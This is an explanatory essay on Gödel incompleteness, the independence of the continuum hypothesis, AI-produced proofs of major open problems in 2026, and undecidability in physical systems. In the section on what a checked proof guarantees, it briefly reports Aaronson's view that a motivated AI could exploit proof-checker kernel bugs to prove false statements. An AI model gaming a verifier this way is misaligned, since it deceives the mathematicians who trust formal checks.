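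The same argument applies to every statement that a machine never halts, and to every formal theory that includes basic arithmetic. For instance, if ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that the six-state machine Antihydra halts, then Antihydra runs forever. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would also prove the conjecture, though using methods beyond PA.

The argument does not cover all of arithmetic. No finite calculation could confirm or refute the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, so if it turned out to be independent of PA, we would still not know whether it was true. Goodstein's theorem is similar, because no finite calculation could show that a Goodstein sequence never reaches 0. We know the theorem is true from the proof with ordinals, not from PA's failure to refute it.

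Calculation usually cannot check statements about infinite sets. Van Atten and Kennedy quote a note that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote in 1940, after hearing Gödel lecture on the continuum hypothesis. Carnap thought there seemed to be a difference between Gödel's unprovable sentences of 1931 and statements of set theory such as the axiom of choice.

### The continuum hypothesis

Two infinite sets have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. In 1873 Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers, the points on a continuous line, than whole numbers. The infinite sizes in order are ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, then ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. Cantor's continuum hypothesis (CH) is that the set of real numbers has size ℵ₁, which means that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

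Gödel proved in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute CH if ZFC is consistent. Inside any universe of sets that satisfies the axioms, he defined a smaller one, the constructible universe L. He built L in stages, adding at each stage only the sets that a formula can define from those already present. L satisfies all the axioms of ZFC and also CH. So if adding CH to ZFC led to a contradiction, ZFC would already be inconsistent.

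In 1963 Paul Cohen proved that ZFC cannot prove CH either, again if ZFC is consistent. His method, *forcing*, enlarges a universe of sets instead of shrinking it. It starts with a countable collection M of sets that satisfies ZFC and adds an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that is not in M. Many requirements definable in M can be met by extending any finite string of digits, such as "contains 10,001 zeros in a row" or "differs somewhere from this particular sequence in M". Since M is countable, one can list these requirements and extend the string to meet them one after another. The resulting sequence differs from every sequence in M, but it is so free of pattern that adding it, along with everything one can build from it and M, gives a larger collection that still satisfies ZFC. Cohen added ℵ₂ such sequences and showed that ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ remained different sizes. Each sequence encodes a real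 number, so the larger collection has at least ℵ₂ real numbers and CH is false in it.

ZFC allows many other sizes for the set of real numbers. *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (Asperó and Schindler, 2025) lists ℵ₃ and ℵ₂₇₃₄₅₃₄₅₃₆₆₇₈₈₉ among the consistent values. But ZFC rules out infinitely many others, including ℵ_ω, the smallest size larger than ℵₙ for every whole number n.

### Whitehead's problem

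Some questions in algebra are also independent of ZFC. An abelian group is a set whose members one can add and subtract, and the order of addition does not matter. It is *free* if it has building blocks such that one can write every member in exactly one way as a sum of whole-number multiples of finitely many blocks. For example, pairs of whole numbers form a free abelian group with blocks (1, 0) and (0, 1).

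In the 1950s J. H. C. Whitehead asked whether every abelian group A with the following property is free. If f maps an abelian group B onto A and respects addition, and the members of B that f sends to 0 form a copy of the integers, then some map g from A back to B also respects addition and satisfies f(g(a)) = a for every a in A. Every free abelian group has this property, because g can send each building block of A to any member of B that f maps to it.

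Whitehead's problem is whether every abelian group A with Ext¹(A, ℤ) = 0 is free. The answer is yes for countable groups. Saharon Shelah proved in 1974 that ZFC does not settle the question for uncountable groups, if ZFC is consistent. If every set belongs to Gödel's constructible universe L, only free groups have this property, but if the continuum hypothesis is false and Martin's axiom is true, some non-free group also has it. Roughly, Martin's axiom guarantees that the universe of sets already contains many of the objects that forcing would add.

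### Do these questions have answers?

Gödel thought that CH had a definite answer and that ZFC was too weak to provide it. He suspected that CH was false, even though he had proved it consistent. In 1947 he suggested that mathematicians might accept a new axiom because of its consequences, much as physicists accept a theory, even if the axiom was not obvious in itself.

Large cardinal axioms are the best candidates so far for settling these questions. Hugh Woodin proved in the 1980s that if there are arbitrarily large cardinals of one particular kind, forcing cannot change any truth about a universe that contains all the real numbers and all of classical analysis. But this result does not cover the continuum hypothesis (CH). Hamkins (2011), in *The set-theoretic multiverse*, compares CH to a light switch, because mild forms of forcing can make it true or false in a larger universe with the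 same large cardinals.

Settling CH therefore requires another kind of axiom, and the leading proposals conflict. Martin's Maximum, which Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Shelah introduced in 1984, is the strongest axiom of the same type as Martin's axiom. It implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers, and hence that CH is false. Woodin once argued against CH, but he now favours Ultimate-L, an axiom that implies CH and would make the universe resemble L while leaving room for all the large cardinals.

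Woodin's programme depends on unproved conjectures, and a recent discovery has cast doubt on them. Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2024), in *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture*, defined a new type of large cardinal, the exacting cardinal. They proved that if ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above another large cardinal of a known type, Woodin's Ultimate-L Conjecture is false. So far they have proved this consistency only by assuming that even stronger axioms, which contradict the axiom of choice, are consistent. Woodin, who had supervised two of the three mathematicians, was not persuaded, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025).

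Hamkins argues that there are many universes of sets, all equally real, and that the continuum hypothesis (CH) is true in some and false in others. He considers the question answered, because set theorists already know in detail how to make CH true or false. He also predicts that nobody will prove or refute CH by finding an obviously true axiom. Once someone showed that an axiom implied CH or its negation, set theorists would stop finding the axiom obvious, because they have worked in universes where the axiom is false.

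In 1986, Christopher Freiling argued that the continuum hypothesis (CH) is false. Suppose each real number x has a countable set f(x) of real numbers attached to it, and someone throws two darts at the number line. The second dart will almost certainly miss the set attached to the first dart's number. By symmetry, the first should miss the set attached to the second's. So there should be two numbers, neither of which lies in the other's set. But if CH is true, the real numbers can be ordered so that only countably many come before each one. Let f(x) contain x and everything before it. Then, of any two numbers, the earlier one lies in the later one's set, which contradicts the conclusion about the darts. Many mathematicians objected that Freiling had assumed that certain sets have a well-defined probability, and they knew of sets that have none.

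Hamkins's prediction is about what set theorists will find convincing, which can change. He says they might have accepted other axioms if history had gone differently, and Hamkins (2026), *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, considers CH as a possible example. In Wolchover, *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, the logician Rachael Alvir sees little reason to think that CH has no answer, because mathematicians often solve old problems with radically new methods.

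Asperó and Schindler argue that anyone who accepts arithmetic should also accept that CH has an answer. Some arithmetical truths, such as the Paris–Harrington theorem, are hard to justify without infinite sets, and some facts about those sets depend on much larger ones. CH concerns only sets of real numbers, which come early in this progression to larger sets, so they question why anyone would stop before reaching them. But Hamkins also accepts infinite sets, and denies only that there is a single correct collection of them. The need for larger sets does not show that such a collection exists.

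Forcing cannot show that an arithmetical statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, is independent of ZFC. L and the universes that forcing produces have the same whole numbers as the universe they come from, so the same arithmetical statements are true in them. If ZFC can prove an arithmetical statement with the help of CH or its negation, it can therefore prove the statement without either. In 2011 Hamkins expected someone to eventually find a comparable method for arithmetic, which would make it harder to believe that there is only one correct system of whole numbers.

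## How much does incompleteness withhold from AI mathematicians?

Between September and November 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down when the motion starts smoothly. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth external force and reaches unlimited speed in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof within 88 hours, producing roughly 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). Another model then took 17 hours to translate the result into the proof checker Lean and verify it.

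On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had posed to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% as solved in full and another 27% in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and also establishes the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

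### Unsolved or unprovable?

Incompleteness did not prevent these results, because each solved problem had an answer that follows from axioms mathematicians already accept. Nobody could have been sure of this beforehand, since Gödel's theorem shows that some questions about whole numbers have no such answer, and the Riemann hypothesis might have been one of them.

We can learn much less from the roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model did not solve. Some may be independent of ZFC, and others may have proofs that the model missed. At every stage, a search for a proof that doesn't exist looks the same as a search that hasn't yet reached a very long proof.

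No algorithm can always tell these cases apart. Suppose an algorithm could confirm the independence of every statement that is independent of ZFC. We could run it alongside a search for a proof and a search for a refutation. One of the three would always succeed, so we could determine, for any statement, whether ZFC proves it. But if ZFC is sound, it proves that a program halts if and only if the program does halt, so we would have solved the halting problem.

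The success rate is also a poor estimate of how common independence is. People usually work on problems they hope to solve, and those who compile lists of open problems have little reason to include a question that logicians have already proved independent.

### Equations with solutions in fractions

In one result from the October release, OpenAI proved that Hilbert's tenth problem is also undecidable when it asks for solutions in rational numbers (fractions) instead of integers.

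The two versions can have different answers. For example, the equation 2x = 1 has a rational solution but no integer one. The rational version is no harder than the integer version, because one can write each rational unknown as a quotient of two integers and clear the denominators. This argument leaves open whether the rational version is easier. The corresponding problem for real numbers is decidable.

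Mathematicians had hoped to prove undecidability by defining the integers inside the rationals. This requires a polynomial F such that a rational number x is an integer exactly when F(x, y₁, …, yₙ) = 0 has a solution in rational numbers y₁, …, yₙ. With such a polynomial, one could take an equation in integers, let its unknowns be rational, and add a copy of F = 0 for each unknown. The enlarged system would have a rational solution exactly when the original equation had an integer one. Adding the squares of the system's equations would combine them into a single equation.

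Julia Robinson defined the integers inside the rationals in 1949, but her definition used the phrase "for all", which a single equation cannot express. In 2016 Jochen Koenigsmann found a polynomial equation that has a rational solution exactly when a given rational number x is *not* an integer. The reduction needs the opposite, an equation that has a rational solution exactly when x is an integer, and nobody could find one.

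There was also a reason to doubt that one existed. Barry Mazur conjectured in 1992 that if you plot all the rational solutions of a system of equations and add every point they come arbitrarily close to, the resulting set has only finitely many connected pieces. As Bhargava and Burungale (2026) explain in *A Diophantine definition of Z in Q*, a polynomial F that defined the integers would contradict this. The solutions of F = 0 would include every integer value of x and no other value. No connected piece could contain points with different values of x, so there would be infinitely many pieces.

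OpenAI's proof needs no such definition. It supposes that an oracle can tell whether any equation has a rational solution, and uses many calls to that oracle to answer one question about integers. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, describes the structure, which amounts to this:

```
define has_integer_solution(P):
    for k = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        if the kth list of integers solves P, return "yes"
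        if the oracle shows that P fails test k, return "no"
```

Each test makes finitely many oracle queries about rational solutions. An equation with an integer solution passes every test, and an equation without one eventually fails. The procedure therefore always stops with the right answer, although the number of tests it needs has no known limit. Since no algorithm can solve the integer problem, no algorithm can replace the oracle.

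The tests represent integers by points on an elliptic curve, a curve with an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Two points on such a curve can be added to give a third. Adding n copies of a suitable point P gives the point nP, which can stand for the integer n. Adding points then adds the integers they stand for, but multiplying those integers is much harder to express. *Why should Z be Diophantine in Q?* (Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux, 2026) traces the main strategy to Thanases Pheidas, whom OpenAI's paper does not cite. Pheidas had expected the strategy to settle the problem.

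### What mathematicians added

OpenAI's proof had no Lean version and relied on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would have undermined it. Bhargava and Burungale removed that dependence in November. They also defined the integers inside the rationals, which the older approach had failed to do. This definition refutes Mazur's conjecture.

They, too, let nP stand for n. Because 2mn = (m + n)² − m² − n², anyone who can express squaring can also express multiplication. They therefore looked for equations that have a rational solution exactly when b = a², for integers a and b. If b were not a², their equations would limit the number of digits in the coordinates of certain points to a fixed multiple of a² + b². They chose points whose coordinates have more digits than that, so the equations have no solution unless b = a².

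The remaining step is to distinguish integers from other rationals. A fraction q with denominator n in lowest terms differs from any integer other than itself by at least 1/n. Bhargava and Burungale's equations confine q to an interval that is shorter than 1/n and contains an integer, so q must be that integer.

Other mathematicians reduced the number of unknowns. *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (Sun, 2026) proves that the problem is undecidable even for equations with 48 unknowns. According to *Z is Diophantine over Q with 26 unknowns* (Sun, 2026), Conant and co-authors defined the integers using 221 unknowns besides x. The paper cuts that number to 26, or to 16 if the abc conjecture is true. That conjecture concerns the prime factors of whole numbers satisfying a + b = c.

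Kozachinskiy and colleagues wanted to make OpenAI's argument easier to understand, and obtained a much shorter proof by assuming three well-known conjectures, including abc. They also point out that a definition of the integers implies that some related problems are harder than the halting problem. For example, even a program with a halting oracle cannot always determine whether the rational solutions of a system all satisfy a further polynomial equation that some of its other solutions do not.

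The new theorem also gives new unprovable statements. By the same argument as for integers, for every consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, there is an equation that has no rational solutions but that the theory cannot prove has none.

### Three terms or four

AI also found an undecidable problem in algebra. The *ideal* generated by a finite list of polynomials is the set of all polynomials that one can make by multiplying each polynomial on the list by any polynomial and adding the results. An ideal can contain polynomials with fewer terms than any on the list. For example, x³ + x² + x + 1 has four terms, but multiplying it by x − 1 gives x⁴ − 1, which has two.

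Algorithms can determine whether an ideal contains a polynomial with one term, or one with at most two. Boege, Hofer and Kahle (2026) show in *Trinomial containment in polynomial ideals is undecidable* that no algorithm can do the same for three. For any polynomial P with integer coefficients, they construct an ideal whose shortest non-zero members have three terms if P = 0 has an integer solution and four if it doesn't.

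The construction stores integers in exponents. It starts with an ideal that contains a three-term polynomial for every list of integers. For a single integer d, the polynomial is 1 − S·Dᵈ − T·D⁻ᵈ, and multiplying by a power of D removes any negative exponent. Further conditions eliminate every three-term polynomial whose exponents do not encode a solution of P = 0. The four-term polynomial S² − T² − S + T satisfies all the conditions, so the shortest length is at most four.

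The problem of whether an ideal contains a three-term polynomial is semidecidable, since a program can list all such polynomials in the ideal. A finite calculation can also determine whether the ideal contains one up to any given degree. But no algorithm can work out in advance how high a degree is enough to check.

The three mathematicians had discussed a reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem several times. OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol found the first valid proof in July 2026. The mathematicians then spent many rounds simplifying and strengthening it, while AI coding agents wrote nearly all of a Lean version.

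### What can a machine do with an independent statement?

An AI system cannot prove or refute a statement from the ZFC axioms if the statement is independent of them, but it may be able to prove that the statement is independent. Such a proof typically assumes that ZFC is consistent and shows that adding either the statement or its negation would not create a contradiction. The proof is finite, like any other, and a proof checker can verify it. Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn published a Lean proof of the independence of the continuum hypothesis in 2020.

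Any proof that a statement is independent of ZFC needs an assumption beyond ZFC, because independence implies that ZFC is consistent, and ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. If the statement is equivalent to saying that a particular program never halts, as Goldbach's conjecture is, a proof of independence would also show that the statement is true.

The system can also work out what follows from the statement and what follows from its negation. Any conclusion that follows from both is a theorem of ZFC. Number theorists proved a conjecture of Gauss this way without knowing whether the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. Erich Hecke derived the conjecture from the hypothesis, and Hans Heilbronn later derived it from the hypothesis's negation.

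Finally, an AI system can propose a new axiom and explore its consequences, perhaps much faster than people can. It might find a contradiction, or show that the axiom leads to a simpler theory. But it cannot establish by proof that the axiom is true. A proof from ZFC would mean that the axiom was not independent, and a proof from stronger axioms would only raise the same question about those axioms. Human mathematicians have the same difficulty, which is why they still disagree about axioms that would settle the continuum hypothesis.

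### Which axioms does Lean assume?

The main theorems in Alpöge's proof depend on Lean's three standard axioms and no others, as Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the announcement. The axioms are:

- *Propositional extensionality*: two statements that imply each other are equal, so one can replace the other anywhere.
- *Choice*: given that a collection is not empty, one may pick a member of it. In Lean this also yields the rule that every statement is either true or false.
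- *Quotient soundness*: when one groups objects by some relation, related objects belong to the same group, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

Lean's logical foundation also includes its basic rules, which provide an endless series of ever larger universes in which to do mathematics. In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed that an earlier version of Lean is consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after adding, for every whole number n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Lean is therefore stronger than ZFC and can prove that ZFC is consistent. A theorem in Lean need not be a theorem of ZFC, although ordinary number theory rarely needs the extra strength.

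Like every other consistent theory of this kind, Lean's has a Gödel sentence and cannot prove its own consistency. But to trust a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, we need to assume only that Lean's axioms are consistent. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a particular program never halts, so if it were false, Lean could also prove its negation, and the axioms would be inconsistent. The Navier–Stokes theorem does not have this form, so trusting a Lean proof of it requires some confidence that the axioms are sound as well as consistent.

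### What does a checked proof guarantee?

Lean's *kernel* is a small program that checks every step of a proof. If the kernel works correctly, any theorem whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. But kernels can have bugs, and Aaronson notes that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses to prove a false statement.

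Checking the same proof with separately written kernels makes this much less likely, because a trick that fools one would probably not fool the others. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that four kernels besides Lean's own checker accepted Alpöge's proof, one of them in less than half an hour.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Someone could define "prime" wrongly and then prove an easy theorem that looked like a famous conjecture. Loeffler and Stoll wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), and it was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities report that two independent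 tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

The evidence for many of the October results was weaker. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A Lean proof may also fail to support the written proof published with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof does not match the written one. The Lean check can still establish the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct.

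Even a faithful formal statement may not match the question mathematicians cared about most. The official Navier–Stokes problem allows an external force, and OpenAI's solution uses one. Scientific American reported that many experts had been thinking of a fluid without such a force, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI's method could work without it. According to Torres, Terence Tao discussed a proposed proof for the unforced case on 20 November, but that proof was still incomplete.

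### Search, length and understanding

The limits AI mathematicians are running into have more to do with the amount of computation needed than with missing axioms. One example is the search for elliptic curves of high *rank*. Every rational point on an elliptic curve is a sum of multiples of a few independent starting points, plus one of a finite set of extra points. The rank is the number of starting points. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports an estimate that people using AI have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. They have found three with a rank of at least 32. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high, and no amount of searching can show that there is a maximum. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three, thinks answering the question would take a new idea.

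Proofs can also be extremely long. The "de Bruijn factor" is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Alpöge's draft of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary prose, so formalization alone does not explain the proof's size. Reading the draft at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. Alpöge expects that the argument can be simplified enormously.

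Because of undecidability, no algorithm can calculate, for every statement, an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. If one could, we could check every text up to that length and find out whether the statement was provable, which would again solve the halting problem. Some short theorems must therefore have extraordinarily long proofs. This result does not show that the Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and someone may still find a short proof.

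Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. At the time of the announcement, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that people had understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, and found OpenAI's paper on it unreadable without AI help. Progress was quicker on Hilbert's tenth problem. Kozachinskiy and colleagues used AI models to study OpenAI's 62-page argument, and by 13 November they had a version about eight pages long, although it relied on unproved conjectures that OpenAI had avoided.

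## Are there questions about physical systems that no one can answer?

Many questions in physics are about what a system does in the long run or at very large sizes, such as whether a drifting particle will ever reach a certain place. Some of these questions are undecidable. To prove this, a theorist usually designs a system whose motion or energy levels imitate a universal Turing machine, so that some physical event happens exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could predict the event for every starting condition would then solve the halting problem. *Undecidability in physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) dates the first rigorous result to 1964 and most of the others to the last 15 years. Like Turing's theorem, these results apply to infinite families of questions and don't show that any particular question is unanswerable.

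### Moore's moving point

In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single moving point can imitate a Turing machine. If the machine's tape contains only 0s and 1s, the symbol under the head and those to its right form the binary digits of a number x between 0 and 1. The symbols to the left of the head, starting with the nearest, form the digits of a second number y. The whole tape is then one point (x, y) in a square.

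When the head moves right, the first digit of x becomes the first digit of y. For example, if x is 0.11 and y is 0.01, they become 0.1 and 0.101. In ordinary fractions, the point moves from (3/4, 1/4) to (1/2, 5/8). In general, x is doubled and any whole part is dropped, while y is halved and 1/2 is added if the digit that moved was 1. Changing the symbol under the head moves the point left or right by 1/2. If each state of the machine has its own square, a computation becomes a point that jumps according to a few simple rules.

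Moore also described a physical version, in which one particle bounces between flat and parabolic mirrors in a three-dimensional box. Almost any question about what the particle eventually does is undecidable.

This differs from chaos, although Moore's point is chaotic too. Each doubling of x also doubles any error in x, so if the head moves right 50 times in a row, an error of one part in 10¹⁵ grows to the width of the square. A system that is merely chaotic is hard to predict only because nobody knows its starting point exactly. Someone who knows the exact starting point in Moore's system can follow the rules to calculate where the point will be after any given number of steps, but no algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether the point will *ever* enter the region that represents halting.

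### Billiards and fluids

Moore suspected that systems with fewer dimensions than his box might be too simple to compute. Miranda and Ramos (2025) proved in *Two-dimensional billiards are Turing complete* that one ball on a flat table with fixed walls can simulate any Turing machine. The ball moves without friction and leaves each wall at the angle at which it arrived.

Their table has corridors for the machine's instructions, and the ball's position across a corridor encodes both the tape and the head's location. Parabolic walls move the head by stretching or shrinking the set of possible paths. A wavy wall sends the ball into one corridor if the current symbol is 0 and another if it is 1. If the machine halts, the ball hits a final wall head-on, retraces its path to the start, and repeats the journey for ever. Otherwise, the path never closes. So no algorithm can determine, for every starting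 position on this table, whether the ball's path is periodic.

The wavy walls need infinitely many waves, which become finer and finer towards certain points. Suppose the interval that encodes the tape is one metre wide. By Miranda and Ramos's formulas, reading the symbol seven squares to the right of the start requires a straight piece of wall about 10⁻¹¹ metres wide, which is smaller than an atom. Nobody could build a table this way that handled more than a few squares of tape.

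Fluids can also imitate Turing machines. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020) describes a steady flow without viscosity (internal friction) on a three-dimensional sphere. No algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether a particle carried by the flow will reach a given region.

*Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes steady fluid flows that imitate a universal machine at any viscosity. Part of the fluid circulates around a ring, and each time a particle comes round, it crosses the same disc at a new point. The rule that determines each crossing point from the previous one carries out the computation. The viscosity term in the Navier–Stokes equations is exactly zero for these flows, so the amount of viscosity makes no difference.

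These flows exist only in certain finite three-dimensional spaces without edges, and only after the distances within the space are changed, generally by a large amount. In a press release, UPC (2026), the Barcelona university that led the work, suggests the result may explain why many rubber ducks lost in the Pacific in 1992 never reached England. The theorem does not support this because it does not cover water in an ordinary ocean, where wind, currents and chaos are enough to make a rubber duck hard to track.

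Terence Tao had hoped to use a fluid that can compute to show that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The fluid would keep making smaller and faster copies of its own motion until its speed became infinite in a finite time. In 2016 he showed that this can happen in a modified version of the equations. The Barcelona flows cannot break down this way because they are steady, so the speed at each point never changes.

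### The spectral gap

The best-known undecidable problem in physics is about energy levels. A quantum system made of finitely many particles, each with finitely many states, can have only certain energies. The state with the lowest energy is the *ground state*, and the *spectral gap* is the difference between its energy and the next lowest.

A square grid of particles in which neighbours interact by the same rule everywhere is *gapped* if the energy gap above its ground state stays larger than some fixed amount as the grid grows. It is *gapless* if the levels above the ground state instead merge into a continuous band. The difference determines much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures. For instance, distant particles in a gapped system are only weakly correlated, while a vanishing gap is typical of a phase transition.

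Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can take the interaction rule of any such system and determine whether the system is gapped or gapless. They constructed an interaction rule for each whole number n. If a fixed universal Turing machine halts on input n, the system has a gap of at least 1, which is as large as the strongest interaction. If the machine runs forever, the system is gapless. The number of states per particle is the same for every n, and the proof uses no systems that fall between gapped and gapless.

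Tiles provide a simple way to turn a computation into energy levels. A *Wang tile* is a square with a colour on each edge, and two tiles may touch only where their colours match. For any Turing machine, one can design tiles so that each row of a tiling represents the machine's tape one step after the row before it. If there is no tile for the halting state, the rows can continue for ever only if the machine never halts. Robert Berger used this idea in 1966 to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every set of tiles, whether it can cover the plane. To make a physical system, let each particle have one state for each type of tile, and let every mismatch between neighbours add one unit of energy. The lowest energy is zero exactly when a perfect tiling exists.

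In this construction, a more complicated machine needs more tiles, and so more states per particle. Cubitt and colleagues kept the number of states fixed by adding a quantum encoding that goes back to Richard Feynman. They gave a row of particles a ground state that combines every moment of the machine's computation at once, each paired with a clock reading. An angle in the interaction rule encodes the digits of n, and the computation begins by reading them off with a standard quantum algorithm.

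An energy penalty for the halting state then raises the lowest energy if the machine halts. But the longer the machine's history, the smaller this increase, and on a large grid the effect of a single machine disappears. The proof therefore needs many copies of the machine. Cubitt and colleagues used Raphael Robinson's set of tiles, whose pattern never repeats but contains squares of sizes 4, 16, 64 and so on. Each square has a copy of the machine along one edge, with a tape as long as that edge. If the machine halts, each square with enough tape adds a small amount of energy, which is the same for all squares of that size. The number of such squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total added energy grows without limit.

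The last step converts this difference in energy into a difference in the gap. Each particle gets one extra state, and the grid has zero energy when all the particles are in it. The computing part of the system is also combined with a second, well-understood system that is gapless, meaning that its energies form a continuous band starting at its ground state. If the machine halts, the energy of the computing part rises far above zero, and the band rises with it. The zero-energy state is then the only ground state, with a gap above it. If the machine never halts, the computing part has an energy below zero after a small adjustment, so the band begins at the ground state and there is no gap.

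As with halting, undecidability implies independence. Cubitt and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that their methods could not identify a specific system for which the usual axioms fail to settle whether there is a gap. A later review, which all three wrote with Perales-Eceiza and others, explains how to construct one. Let n describe a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the search never ends and the system is gapless, but ZFC cannot prove that the system has no gap.

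### Chains, and the gap without edges

Tiling cannot be used to prove undecidability for a chain of particles, because a simple algorithm can decide whether a set of tiles can fill a line. Once a tile appears a second time, the pattern since its first appearance can repeat for ever. Physicists also have much better methods for calculating the properties of chains than of grids.

Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2018) nevertheless proved, in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*, that the problem is undecidable for chains. In their construction, marker states divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the machine. A segment's energy is raised if the machine runs out of tape before halting, and lowered very slightly if the machine halts in time. The reduction is smaller for longer segments. If the machine halts, the lowest-energy arrangement therefore repeats segments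 just long enough for it to do so, and the total reduction grows with the length of the chain. Halting makes these chains gapless, the reverse of the result for grids.

Both proofs concern finite systems that have particular edges and grow without limit. Edges can have low-energy disturbances of their own, so a system may appear gapless although its interior is gapped. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, studied the *bulk gap*, which depends only on the energy of local disturbances in an infinite system without edges. Their algorithm tests whether a proposed gap is consistent with the laws of quantum mechanics on a finite patch. If it isn't, the infinite system cannot have a gap that large. Bigger patches and more thorough tests give upper bounds that come as close to the true gap as desired.

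No algorithm can produce lower bounds that approach the gap of every system. Xu and colleagues constructed a chain for each program, with a bulk gap of 0 if the program halts and at least 4 if it doesn't. If such an algorithm existed, one could run it alongside the algorithm for upper bounds until either an upper bound fell below 4 or a lower bound rose above 0, which would solve the halting problem. With upper bounds alone, one can eventually confirm that a chain in this family is gapless, but no general method can confirm that it is gapped. No algorithm can calculate in advance how long the upper bounds will take to come within a given distance of the gap.

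The upper bounds can still inform real research questions. Physicists disagree about whether a standard model of magnetism on the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons, has a gap. Simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence that it does, and others in 2017 found signs that it does not. Xu and colleagues calculated that the bulk gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours, down from an earlier bound of 1.21, although they did not account for rounding errors. This does not settle whether the gap is zero, and nobody has shown that the question is independent of the usual axioms.

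A similar argument about bounds has solved a problem in quantum theory. In a *non-local game*, two players who share entangled particles but cannot communicate answer a referee's questions. Physicists have two mathematical descriptions of the players' separation, and Boris Tsirelson's problem was whether both always give the same best chance of winning. Trying out strategies gives rising lower bounds on the value under one description, and another method gives falling upper bounds on the value under the other. If the two values were always equal, the bounds would meet and an algorithm could calculate the best chance. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that no algorithm can even distinguish games where it is 1 from games where it is at most 1/2. The two descriptions must therefore give different values for some game.

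### Decidable but unprovable

A quantum system on a grid is *frustration-free* if a single state of the whole grid gives every pair of neighbouring sites its lowest possible energy. Some systems have no such state, because a state that minimizes the energy of one pair does not minimize the energy of the next. For a grid of a particular size, a finite calculation can check whether the system is frustration-free. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, asked whether an algorithm can check this for all sizes at once.

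Shiraishi proved that for each number d of states per particle, there is a size L(d) such that any system that is frustration-free at that size is frustration-free at every size. An algorithm can therefore decide the problem for each d by checking a grid of size L(d). Each d allows infinitely many systems, because the strengths of the interactions can vary in infinitely many ways, so the algorithm could not simply work through a finite list of systems.

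The proof describes the interaction with 2d⁴ numbers. A system is frustration-free at a given size exactly when these numbers satisfy certain polynomial equations, and larger sizes add more equations. Hilbert proved that any infinite list of polynomial equations in a fixed number of unknowns has the same solutions as some finite part of the list. That finite part involves only grids up to some size, which is L(d). His theorem guarantees that the finite part exists but gives no general way to find it.

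Shiraishi then took a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, translated it into Wang tiles, and translated the tiles into a grid of particles. The grid is frustration-free at every size exactly when ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the grid is frustration-free, but ZFC cannot prove that it is.

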